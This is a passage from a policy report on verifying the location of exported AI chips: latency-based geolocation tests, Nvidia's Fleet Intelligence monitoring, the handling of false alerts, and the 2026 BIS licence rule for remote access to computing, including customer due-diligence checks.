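Bill Foster, a US congressman, describes a much more local version in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. A trusted electronic module would sit near the GPUs and challenge them directly. If a GPU returned a signed answer in under 10 microseconds, it would have to be within 1.5 km of the module, because even light in a vacuum couldn't make a longer round trip in that time. An ordinary processor usually takes well over 10 microseconds to produce a 384-bit signature, so the GPU would need special hardware or a fast step like Brands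 and Chaum's. Someone would also have to install each module and make sure nobody moved it.

### How often honest chips would fail

Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with measured ping times between cities. In their example, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Either the chip is in Tokyo, or the company has resold it to a buyer in Shanghai.

| | Chip in Tokyo | Chip in Shanghai |
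|---|---|---|
| One-way time to Osaka | 4.665 ms | 24.24 ms |
| Limit in glass fibre | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Straight-line distance to Osaka | About 400 km | About 1,360 km |
| Conclusion | Not in China | China possible |

They conclude that the chip in Tokyo is not in China, and that the chip in Shanghai needs further investigation. The first conclusion is less secure than it looks. The nearest part of China, close to the North Korean and Russian borders, is about 960 km from Osaka, which is less than 30 km beyond the calculated limit on the chip's distance. If the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,400 km, and Shanghai would fall within it. A landmark in Tokyo would fix this.

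Brass and Aarne tried other ping times and found that many chips in allowed locations would probably fail the stricter test, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". They call these results false negatives because the check fails to confirm an allowed location, but for the authority that has to follow them up, they are false alarms.

This can easily happen in South Korea. In June 2024, Microsoft's published figures gave a typical round-trip time of about 10 ms between its data-centre regions in Seoul and Busan, which are roughly 325 km apart. At the speed of light in glass fibre, that delay would only show that a chip in Busan was within 1,000 km of a landmark in Seoul, an area that includes Beijing, Shanghai and all of North Korea. To rule out China, the reply would have to arrive within about 3.9 ms. To rule out North Korea, whose border is about 38 km from Seoul, it would have to arrive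 within 0.38 ms, which is impossible from Busan. Chips in Seoul might need a landmark in the same building.

Some routes are so indirect that the check can't rule out any location on Earth. Brass and Aarne report an average round-trip time of 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. A 356 ms round trip shows only that the two endpoints are within 35,600 km of each other, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

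The IAPS design note proposes reducing false alarms by repeating the check over hours or days and investigating only chips that keep failing. This works well for temporary congestion. If a chip had an independent 10% chance of failing the check each day, its chance of failing five days in a row would be 1 in 100,000. But chips in a data centre whose traffic always takes a long detour will fail every day. These failures would be easy to recognise because every chip at the site would fail together. A closer landmark or a single inspection could clear them all.

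### Tests on real hardware

Someone has already built a working prototype on Nvidia H100s. Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary", and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the prototype's landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service for renting computing by the second. Neither account names the builder or gives the measured times and errors. The prototype is good evidence that an H100 can take part in such an exchange, but it does not show how accurately the chip can be located. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, Nvidia has since written its own software to estimate a chip's location from its delay to Nvidia's servers.

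Alpay and Alpay tried to confirm the locations of GPU servers they had rented. For a server in Sofia, they timed messages to 30 internet measurement points. The smallest of the resulting circles had a radius of 3,168 km. They then tested 11 false locations against the timings, which ruled out nine, including New York, Singapore and Tokyo, but not Reykjavik.

They got much better results from RIPE Atlas, a volunteer network of small measurement devices around the world:

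| GPU | Devices that answered | Distance limit from nearest device | Placed within | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 169 | 79 km | 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |

Both tests used almost the same number of devices, so the difference in precision came mainly from the distance to the nearest device. One of the 169 devices in the B200 test reported an impossibly short time because its registered location was wrong. Alpay and Alpay discarded that measurement because it was inconsistent with all the others, which a verifier with only one or two landmarks could not have done.

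These tests are more encouraging about locating a server on a network than about locating a particular chip. The RIPE Atlas devices timed an open port on the server, and the GPU did not sign the timed answers. A machine at the claimed site could therefore have answered while a GPU in another country did the work. Alpay and Alpay try to address this by recording the GPU's fingerprint in the same certificate, but the fingerprint was not part of the timed exchange. The tests also relied on the providers' claims about where the sites were, so they measured agreement with those claims rather than with independently verified locations.

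Other researchers have reached similar precision without GPUs. The IAPS design note cites a European experiment that located computers to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and an American one, *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues, that did about as well with 450. These results come from regions with dense, well-connected networks. Precision could be worse in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, which matter more for smuggling.

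### How many landmarks, and at what cost

Brass and Aarne think that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough to rule out that a chip is in a restricted country. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each, because they are far from China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each landmark might cover only a single large city. A landmark covers a site well if the upper limit it normally gives for the distance to a chip there is shorter than the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory.

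They put the cost of the whole system at under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher figure, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, plus up to $1 million for new firmware. They attribute it to the same IAPS work. Transformer gives the assumptions behind it, which explain most of the gap:

| | Brass and Aarne | Later IAPS estimate |
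|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | Several dozen at most | 100 to 500 |
| Set-up cost per landmark | $1,500–$3,000 | Not separate |
| Yearly cost per landmark | $2,000–$6,500 | About $25,000 |
| Yearly cost of the network | $100,000–$325,000 for 50 landmarks | $2.5 million–$12.5 million |

With 50 landmarks, Brass and Aarne's figures total $375,000 to $1.1 million over three years, so their total of under $1 million is plausible for a small network. The later estimate includes at least twice as many landmarks, each costing four to twelve times as much per year. Some of the extra landmarks may be for precision, since AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 can give good accuracy worldwide. The higher price may allow for staff and security, which Brass and Aarne's rough calculation barely covers. "Under $1 million" also referred first to the price of the whole system and later to the price of the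 firmware.

Even the highest figure, $12.5 million a year, is small compared with the value of the chips. Spread over about 7 million recent Nvidia GPUs, it is about $1.80 per GPU a year. The operator could also save money by using servers rented from cloud companies, as the H100 prototype did. The IAPS design note advises choosing data centres that connect directly to ordinary internet providers, because some cloud companies route traffic through private networks that add delay.

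### What the method cannot catch

A chip can respond to a location check only when it is switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method is therefore of little use during shipping and storage, when smugglers often divert chips. Some lawful data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a US bill that would require location checks, says these data centres could use on-site audits instead.

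A smuggled chip will normally stop responding to location checks. A missing response is informative only if there is a record of where each chip should be and when its owner planned to turn it on. With such a record, regular checks at Megaspeed would have shown that about 50,000 GPUs were not responding from its sites, but not whether those GPUs were in China or in unopened boxes.

If a laboratory extracts a chip's device key, another computer near the landmark can answer in the chip's place. Whoever controls a landmark can also report false times. In one study cited by Brass and Aarne, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift an estimated position by about 700 km. A check that relies on one fast answer is even more exposed, because a single landmark reporting false times could clear any chip. The verifier could require fast answers to two or three landmarks under separate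 control.

The landmarks can also check each other. ASF and GeoComply suggest having them exchange timed messages, so that a landmark that moved or reported false timings would no longer be consistent with the rest. *BFT-PoLoc* adds signatures to the timing messages and uses the geometry of the whole network to limit the influence of dishonest landmarks. Both defences assume that most landmarks are honest, so it would be unwise to put many of them in a country whose government might want to seize them.

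If the verifier assumes that signals travel through glass, an operator could still make a chip seem closer than it is by using an unusually fast private link. Sending messages most of the way by radio or laser might make the chip seem up to a third closer, though converting the signal at each end would lose some of the time saved. Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum removes this threat, but the verifier must then accept more false alarms or use more landmarks.

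### Is it ready to use?

Industry groups think lawmakers are moving too fast. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. According to Transformer, they called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and warned that the rules might cost too much and still fail. They asked for a full technical review and for the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before any requirement took effect.

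CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. It notes that Nvidia itself has described software-based location checks as technically feasible. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security purposes, according to Reuters, although it has much less reason to falsify those locations than a smuggler trying to deceive BIS.

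The critics are right that the published evidence is thin. Showing that the software is feasible doesn't show that the check is reliable, and no public results cover large numbers of GPUs in the countries where diversion is most common. CAIS Action Fund says the method would locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). That matches the distance limit in the B200 test almost exactly, but the limit in the V100 test was nearly four times as large. A trial on several thousand GPUs in Malaysia and Singapore, with inspectors confirming their locations, would measure the false-alarm rate at a small fraction of the cost of a global rollout.

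Critics also argue that a determined smuggler could get around the checks. Avellar and Grunewald accept this, but think a check is worth having if it makes diversion more expensive. Brass and Aarne compare it to a spam filter, which is useful even though it misses some spam. At present a broker may need only a shell company and a signed promise not to resell. With regular checks, the broker would have to explain why hundreds of chips had stopped responding, or convincingly fake the location of every one of them for years. Most brokers probably could not do this. A state might, but it would have to devote money and expertise to every batch of chips, and a single mistake could expose its supplier.

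## Run location checks on a working fleet

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already reports the identity and approximate location of more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It began as a way for data centres to spot overheating and failing GPUs. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service to help prevent smuggling, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Because Nvidia designed the software for willing customers, parts of it are poorly suited to catching those with something to hide.

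### What the software reports

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server with GPUs. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects. To enrol a server, the customer creates a token on Nvidia's website, and the agent exchanges it for credentials, according to Nvidia's *Usage*. The service is free, and Nvidia says the agent should use less than 1% of the processor's time.

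The agent then sends three kinds of data. Nvidia's *Configuration* gives the default intervals:

| Data | What it includes | Default interval | Can the customer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Temperature, power, load, memory use, errors | 1 minute | Yes |
| Inventory | Serial numbers of the GPUs and chassis, UUIDs, software versions | 1 hour | Yes |
| Attestation | Signed evidence from each GPU | 24 hours | Yes |

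The attestation follows the usual procedure for a single chip, and Nvidia's servers check the evidence. But Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For an H100 or H200, the service relies on the serial number that the server's software reports, which a dishonest operator can falsify. The H100 has a device key, so Nvidia could probably add attestation without changing the hardware.

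### How the service works out a location

For each server, the service stores a public internet address, city, country and coordinates, according to Nvidia's *Get detailed node information*. Nvidia's documentation does not explain how the service calculates the location. The Decoder, summarising a Reuters report, says the software measures the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based services. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also describes delay measurements, combined with telemetry.

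Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the tool can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A delay can show that a chip is that close to a server only if the reply arrives within about 0.3 milliseconds, after subtracting processing time, so Nvidia would need a server in or near the same city as the chip. Without one, a precise location must come partly from typical delays or from the internet address, and an owner can distort both.

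It is also unclear whether the GPU signs the message that Nvidia times. The Decoder reports that the software uses the GPU's confidential-computing features, which suggests that the GPU might. If Nvidia times an ordinary message and attests the GPU separately, the timing locates only the server's network connection.

The customer also enters a location. Servers belong to "compute zones", which normally correspond to data centres. Nvidia's *Inventory* says the agent passes on the zone that the customer chose for each server, and Nvidia's *CLI guide* says the customer can edit the zone's city and coordinates. The service stores the zone's location separately from the individual server's location. An auditor should compare the two and ask about any difference.

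### Who sees the results

The customer's staff log in through Nvidia's website to see their own fleet. Nvidia hosts the service, so it also receives the data. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) says the aim is to let customers show the identity and location of their GPUs when BIS audits them. None of the published descriptions mentions a direct feed to BIS.

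The inventory report is probably the most useful output for an audit. It lists each server's serial numbers and location, and the dates it joined and left the service. According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, the customer can download a copy that carries Nvidia's digital signature. The signature shows that the file came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the servers sent accurate information.

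Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says the service keeps data for 365 days by default and that the customer can change the period. The default is much shorter than the five years for export records, so an auditor looking into a two-year-old sale might find the invoice but no location history, unless the customer had saved old reports.

### What the customer can switch off

A customer can turn off each kind of data separately, stop the agent, or "unenrol" a server, which deletes the server's credentials and ends its reports. An offline mode writes health data to a file on the customer's disk. Data centres without an internet connection may need this mode, but Nvidia cannot measure a delay from a saved file.

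These choices are reasonable in an optional maintenance service, but in a compliance system someone has to notice when the data stop and be able to demand an explanation. Nvidia's contracts would need to specify which data the neocloud must send, how often, and how long a server may go without reporting.

Some recent additions to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* would help. The release notes describe a dedicated signal that shows whether each agent is running, a chart of the percentage of machines online over the past ten days, and an option to remove machines automatically after a long time offline. Removed machines still appear in inventory reports with a removal date, so an auditor can ask where their GPUs went.

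### From an optional service to a requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced the software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. The announcement did not mention location checks, which the public learned about from Reuters. Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, and it was still voluntary.

By early November, enrolment was no longer entirely voluntary in Southeast Asia. Cloud companies there had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The 30 November requirement covers neoclouds anywhere outside the United States, apparently whether or not they want partner status.

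Nvidia reportedly imposed other conditions in the same month. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company told foreign cloud providers to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia also began asking neoclouds for customer lists before allocating GPUs to them. A new compliance chief will report to Jensen Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

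Most of the terms of the Fleet Intelligence requirement are still unknown:

| Term | What is known |
|---|---|
| Who must enrol | Neoclouds established outside the United States |
| Contracts | Unclear whether the requirement applies to past sales or only new ones |
| Chips | No published list; the software supports the A100 and most later data-centre GPUs |
| Deadline | Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date |
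| Penalty for refusal | None announced |

Nvidia could stop supplying a neocloud that refused. Demand for its newest GPUs exceeds supply, so this would seriously threaten any neocloud that wanted to grow. It would matter much less to a front company that already had the chips it wanted. Nvidia would therefore have more influence if it required enrolment before delivering the first order and released later batches only as the earlier ones came online. Faisal reports that Nvidia can already take chips back if the data centre meant to house them falls behind schedule, so its contracts can evidently include such conditions.

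At least one reseller seems willing to cooperate on those terms. Richard Rudometkin is a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He was more worried about the new US licence rules, which he said were adding compliance work for honest customers who had already passed screening.

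### How much of the installed base it covers

The 100,000 monitored GPUs are about 1.4% of the roughly 7 million recent GPUs that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. The share may now be lower, because Nvidia has sold more GPUs in the year since. Nvidia's cloud service, DGX Cloud, alone has "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs.

The new requirement should raise the number, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many GPUs non-US neoclouds own. If they owned 10% of the 7 million, full compliance would bring 700,000 GPUs into the system. The other 90% would remain outside it unless their owners enrolled voluntarily.

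| What stays outside | Why | What could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in transit or storage | They have no power or network connection | Shipping records and label checks |
| Universities, banks and other buyers that are not neoclouds | Nvidia's requirement does not name them | Licence conditions and site visits |
| A100, H100 and H200 chips | The service monitors them but does not attest them | Separate attestation for the H100 and H200; visits for the A100 |
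| Servers that nobody enrolled | The service knows only about enrolled servers | Comparison with sales records |
| Chips from AMD, Google and others | The software is for Nvidia hardware | Similar systems from those companies |

The unenrolled servers are the most serious gap, because a neocloud that was diverting chips would not enrol them. If Megaspeed had enrolled only the roughly 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found at its sites, the dashboard could have shown every one of them online, attested and in the right country, without showing the other 50,000.

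To find such a gap, Nvidia has to divide the number of GPUs enrolled by the number the customer bought. In this example, that is 86,000 out of 136,000, or 63%, which should prompt an immediate inquiry. Server builders would have to tell Nvidia which serial numbers they sold to whom, because Nvidia's invoices do not cover those sales.

A neocloud also needs time to install its GPUs. Nvidia could allow, say, 90 days between delivery and enrolment, and then inspect any GPUs still in boxes. Without a deadline, a customer could always say that the building for its missing GPUs wasn't ready.

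### How to handle an alert

Fleet Intelligence already sends alerts by email or Slack, mostly about hardware faults, lost connections and security updates. The customer can mute a type of alert for its whole fleet, so alerts about possible diversion should go to Nvidia's compliance staff or an outside auditor as well as to the customer.

A GPU may raise an alert because it has gone silent, because it seems to have moved, or because it appears to be somewhere implausible. Each has common innocent explanations:

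| Alert | Innocent explanations | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Power cut, firewall change, crashed driver, repair | Are other servers at the site silent too? |
| Moved | Planned relocation, new internet provider, GPU swapped during a repair | Did the chassis and its other GPUs move too? |
| Implausible place | Traffic sent through an office abroad, error in an address database | Do other landmarks measure a similar distance? |

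The software itself can cause alerts. According to Nvidia's release notes, a hung driver once stopped the agent from sending data, and a single GPU that the software failed to detect stopped a whole server from sending its first inventory. An error also gave some GB200 GPUs duplicate serial numbers, which a verifier could easily have mistaken for a forgery. Nvidia has fixed all three faults, but new versions will probably have others.

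Nvidia's user documentation does not set out a procedure for suspected diversion. A reasonable one might have five steps:

1. **Repeat the measurement.** The verifier requests a new attestation and times the server from several landmarks over at least a day.
2. **Ask the operator.** The operator gets a few working days to explain, with evidence such as a repair ticket or shipping papers.
3. **Compare the registry.** The verifier checks whether anyone has recorded a sale, repair or move, and whether the serial number has appeared at another site. Until a chip registry exists, the verifier has to use the sales records of Nvidia and the server builders.
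4. **Inspect.** Someone visits the site, or the operator turns the server on during a video call and requests an attestation from it.
5. **Cut off supply or support.** Nvidia stops selling to the operator and refuses warranty repairs until it accounts for the chips.

The verifier's pace through these steps would depend on the evidence. If a GPU passes attestation and gives a fast answer to a landmark in China, the verifier has little reason to wait a week for the operator's explanation. It should check the licence first, because some chips can be in China legally. The verifier should wait longer if a GPU doesn't respond, since the cause could be a broken fan or smuggling.

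Nvidia also has to decide how many missing GPUs justify cutting off a customer. A neocloud with 10,000 GPUs that cannot account for one of them has probably made a mistake in its repair log. If it cannot account for 500, Nvidia would have good reason to stop selling to it. Stopping new sales is a better first penalty than withholding security updates, which would leave the neocloud's lawful customers exposed. Nvidia would also need to tell server builders and distributors to stop selling to the neocloud, because Megaspeed reportedly kept importing after Nvidia cut it off.

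Cutting off supply does not recover the missing chips. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia could not use the software to switch off GPUs it found in China, though it could probably use the data to work out how they got there.

### How many alerts would be false

If a verifier checked 100,000 GPUs a day and 0.1% of them failed for innocent reasons, it would get 100 false alerts a day, or 36,500 a year. At two hours each, resolving them would take 73,000 hours a year, or about 40 full-time staff. The 0.1% is an assumption, since Nvidia does not appear to have published a false-alarm rate.

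A second check will not clear every honest GPU that fails the first, because some faults persist. A server with a dead power supply, for example, will also fail tomorrow. If failures were independent, the chance of an honest GPU failing twice would be 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million, and the whole fleet would produce only one false alert every ten days.

Grouping the alerts helps more, because GPUs in the same building tend to fail together. Suppose the 100,000 GPUs are spread over 50 sites, with 2,000 at each site and eight in each server. Suppose also that half of the 36,500 alerts come from outages that silence a whole site and half from faults that silence one server, and that a second check a day later clears 80% of the server faults but none of the site outages.

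| How the verifier counts alerts | Server or GPU alerts a year | Site alerts a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each GPU | 36,500 | – | 36,500 |
| One for each server or site | 18,250 ÷ 8 = 2,281 | 18,250 ÷ 2,000 = 9 | 2,290 |
| The same, after a second check | 20% of 2,281 = 456 | 9 | 465 |

The verifier now has between one and two cases a day instead of 100. At two hours each, these cases would take 930 hours a year, about half of one person's time. Under the same assumptions, a fleet of 7 million GPUs would produce about 32,500 cases a year and need around 36 staff.

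Grouping alerts by site could also hide a real diversion. A smuggler could remove two servers while a whole site was offline, and a verifier who saw only one site alert might close it when most of the GPUs came back online. The verifier should therefore compare the serial numbers from before and after every outage. A site where every GPU permanently stops responding is the most suspicious case, so the verifier should not treat a site alert as a minor fault just because it is a single alert.

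Even after this filtering, most alerts would be false. Suppose smugglers took 40 servers, or 320 GPUs, from the fleet in a year. If the verifier counted each GPU separately, about one alert in 115 would be real. Grouping the GPUs and running a second check would raise that to about one in 13. That rate would justify a phone call, and perhaps an inspection if the operator cannot explain the alert, but it is much too low to justify cutting off a customer automatically.

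The number of false alerts also depends on how long the verifier waits before raising one. Fleet Intelligence sends health data every minute, so 12,500 servers would send 18 million reports a day. If one report in 100,000 went missing and each missing report raised an alert, the verifier would get 180 alerts a day. Waiting for three missed daily attestations in a row would make more sense. This would give a smuggler up to three days' head start, but the verifier would still learn of the loss far sooner than from approved data centres' six-monthly inventory reports.

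## Establish who rents the chips

A chip can pass every check described so far and still be used by a company that could not legally buy it. Suppose a cloud company in Johor owns 2,000 H100s with genuine labels, valid device keys and fast responses to a landmark in Singapore. It rents 1,000 of them to an AI developer in Shenzhen. All the chips stay in their declared racks while the developer's engineers log in over the internet, upload their data, train a model and download it as a set of files small enough to fit on one hard drive.

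Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, also supplies computing to Chinese companies from data centres in South-east Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). An inspector could confirm that all its GPUs were in place without learning anything about those customers.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

The EAR control goods, software and technology, and BIS long held that rented computing was none of these. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also held that a US company exported nothing by letting a foreigner use a program on its server, provided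 that the foreigner could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

This position mattered much more after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of AI chips. A Chinese developer that could not import an H100 could legally rent one in Malaysia. Renting still had limits. In May 2025, for example, BIS warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud company would train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover training models for ordinary commercial chatbots.

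### The new licence for remote access

The rule that changed this took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The title reflects an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official terminology.

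The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the party doing so knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" volume of computing to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

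The rule still legally controls the chip, not the rental. It can apply to a chip that never moves because the EAR count a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer. If a data centre receives 2,000 H100s for Malaysian customers and a year later starts renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator now needs a licence, even if they bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position but doesn't completely overturn it.

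The new section appears not to cover chips inside the United States. When Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Virginia, nobody exports it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers". A Chinese company that rents the same number of chips in Virginia instead of Johor would therefore apparently not trigger the requirement.

### The separate licence for five countries

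The same rule contains a second licence requirement, which depends on where the chips go, not on who rents them. The two requirements are easy to confuse because both affect data centres in South-east Asia.

| | Remote-access licence | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant computing for a company based in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or a D:5 country | A shipment to, or a transfer within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
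| Data centres affected | Any outside the United States | Those in the five countries |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Buyers with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent, if the seller reports the transaction |

A Malaysian bank that buys 16 H100s for its own use needs a seller with a five-country licence, but the remote-access rule does not affect the bank. An American cloud company can ship 5,000 GPUs to its own data centre in Malaysia without a five-country licence. But if it plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a remote-access licence, because section 744.24 does not exempt American companies.

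The rule also affects foundries and packaging companies, which must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip. The rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. This should make it harder for a Chinese chip designer to order AI chips through a company in a third country.

Morrison Foerster notes that when BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Under that rule, US controls apply to many chips made abroad with US technology. Without it, the new licences would barely apply to chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

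### How many chips reach the threshold

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the number of H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 = 758.05

On these figures, 758 H100s total 11,999,140, just under the threshold, and the 759th crosses it. Rounding the chip's speed up very slightly would put 758 over the threshold, so no sensible operator would rely on that margin. With eight-GPU servers, the 95th server crosses the threshold.

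Far fewer Blackwell chips are needed to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. Nvidia's specifications give the B200 about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros. Its TPP is therefore 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, and 334 of them exceed the threshold. The version of the chip in the GB300 rack performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers. BIS uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP, so this chip's TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. Two hundred of these chips reach the threshold exactly, and 201 exceed it.

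| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Whole machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 eight-GPU servers |
| H100 or H200 | 15,830 | 759 | 95 eight-GPU servers |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 eight-GPU servers |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks of 72 |

TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, not on how long it uses them. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend gets 48,000 chip-hours and exceeds the threshold. One that rents 700 H100s for a year gets 6.1 million chip-hours, over 120 times as much computing, but stays below the threshold and doesn't need a licence. Counting chips makes the rule simpler to apply, since a provider knows how many it has promised before the work begins.

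The total includes computing at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Bangkok from one provider, each site supplies 6.3 million TPP and the two together supply 12.7 million. The provider therefore needs a licence only if the sites count as linked. Most large cloud companies connect their data centres in some way, and the firm advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds sites together. It also suggests that operators consider keeping the computing they rent to customers from Macau and D:5 countries separate from the rest.

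The official text is also unclear about whether several customers' shares add up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in one passage to computing for "an entity" and in others to computing for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, no single company comes near the threshold, but together they exceed it. A cautious provider would add its customers' shares together until BIS clarifies the rule.

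### Headquarters, ownership and knowledge

Whether section 744.24 covers a customer depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, not where its engineers work. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is covered even if all its staff live in Singapore. The Shanghai office of an American bank is not covered, although shipping it a chip would still require a licence.

To find a company's ultimate parent, a checker follows control up the ownership chain. Suppose a group in Shenzhen owns 60% of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 60% of a Singapore AI company. The checker should normally treat the Shenzhen group as the ultimate parent, because it controls the holding company, which controls the AI company. This is so even though the group's economic share of the AI company is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6).

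Some companies have no parent. Three unrelated Chinese investors could each own 30% of a Singapore start-up without any of them controlling it, and the company might pass the parent test despite being 90% Chinese-owned. The required due diligence is broader than that test. Data centres, foundries and exporters must look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or the D:5 countries, so a provider would have to find out about the three investors and then decide whether they act together.

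"Knowledge" has its usual EAR meaning, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. An exporter that ships to a cloud company needs the remote-access licence only if it has reason to suspect a Chinese tenant, and having read a press release about the tenant is probably reason enough. The EAR normally do not cover a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value, but Morrison Foerster says sellers may not use that exemption when there is knowledge of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

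The exemption for commercial recommender systems covers software that chooses which products a shop displays or which video a social network plays next. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. But the same GPUs can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day, and a provider that knows only a customer's name and order size has to rely on the customer to say which they are being used for.

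Data centres that already provided significant computing to these companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which could cut them off from new chips. Under the text, they must obtain the licence by that date, so the time BIS takes to decide counts towards the 90 days. A separate 30-day provision protects some shipments already on their way.

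The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide applications for the remote-access licence case by case. It had already adopted this approach in January 2026 for certain sales to China itself, but only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives the H200 as an example of a chip that qualifies, while the B200's TPP is too high. The description of the remote-access licence contains no such ceiling, so BIS could in principle let a Chinese company rent B200s abroad even though it would be unlikely to let the company import them.

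### Checking a customer

A provider cannot apply any of these tests without know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks have long used to find out whose money they are handling. For a cloud company, a full check might look like this:

| What to establish | Evidence | Reason to look closer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | An extract that the provider gets directly from the company registry; proof that the signatory can act for the company | A registration only a few weeks old, or an address shared with hundreds of companies |
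| Ownership | A chart of every layer up to the ultimate parent, checked against registries and accounts | A layer in a country that keeps owners secret |
| Line of business | Products, staff, funding and a plan for the computing | A trading company with three employees that wants 1,000 GPUs |
| Payment | A bank account in the customer's name and the source of the money | A different company pays the bill |
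| Resale of capacity | A declaration of who will use the chips, and a contract term requiring the same checks on them | The customer refuses to name its own customers |

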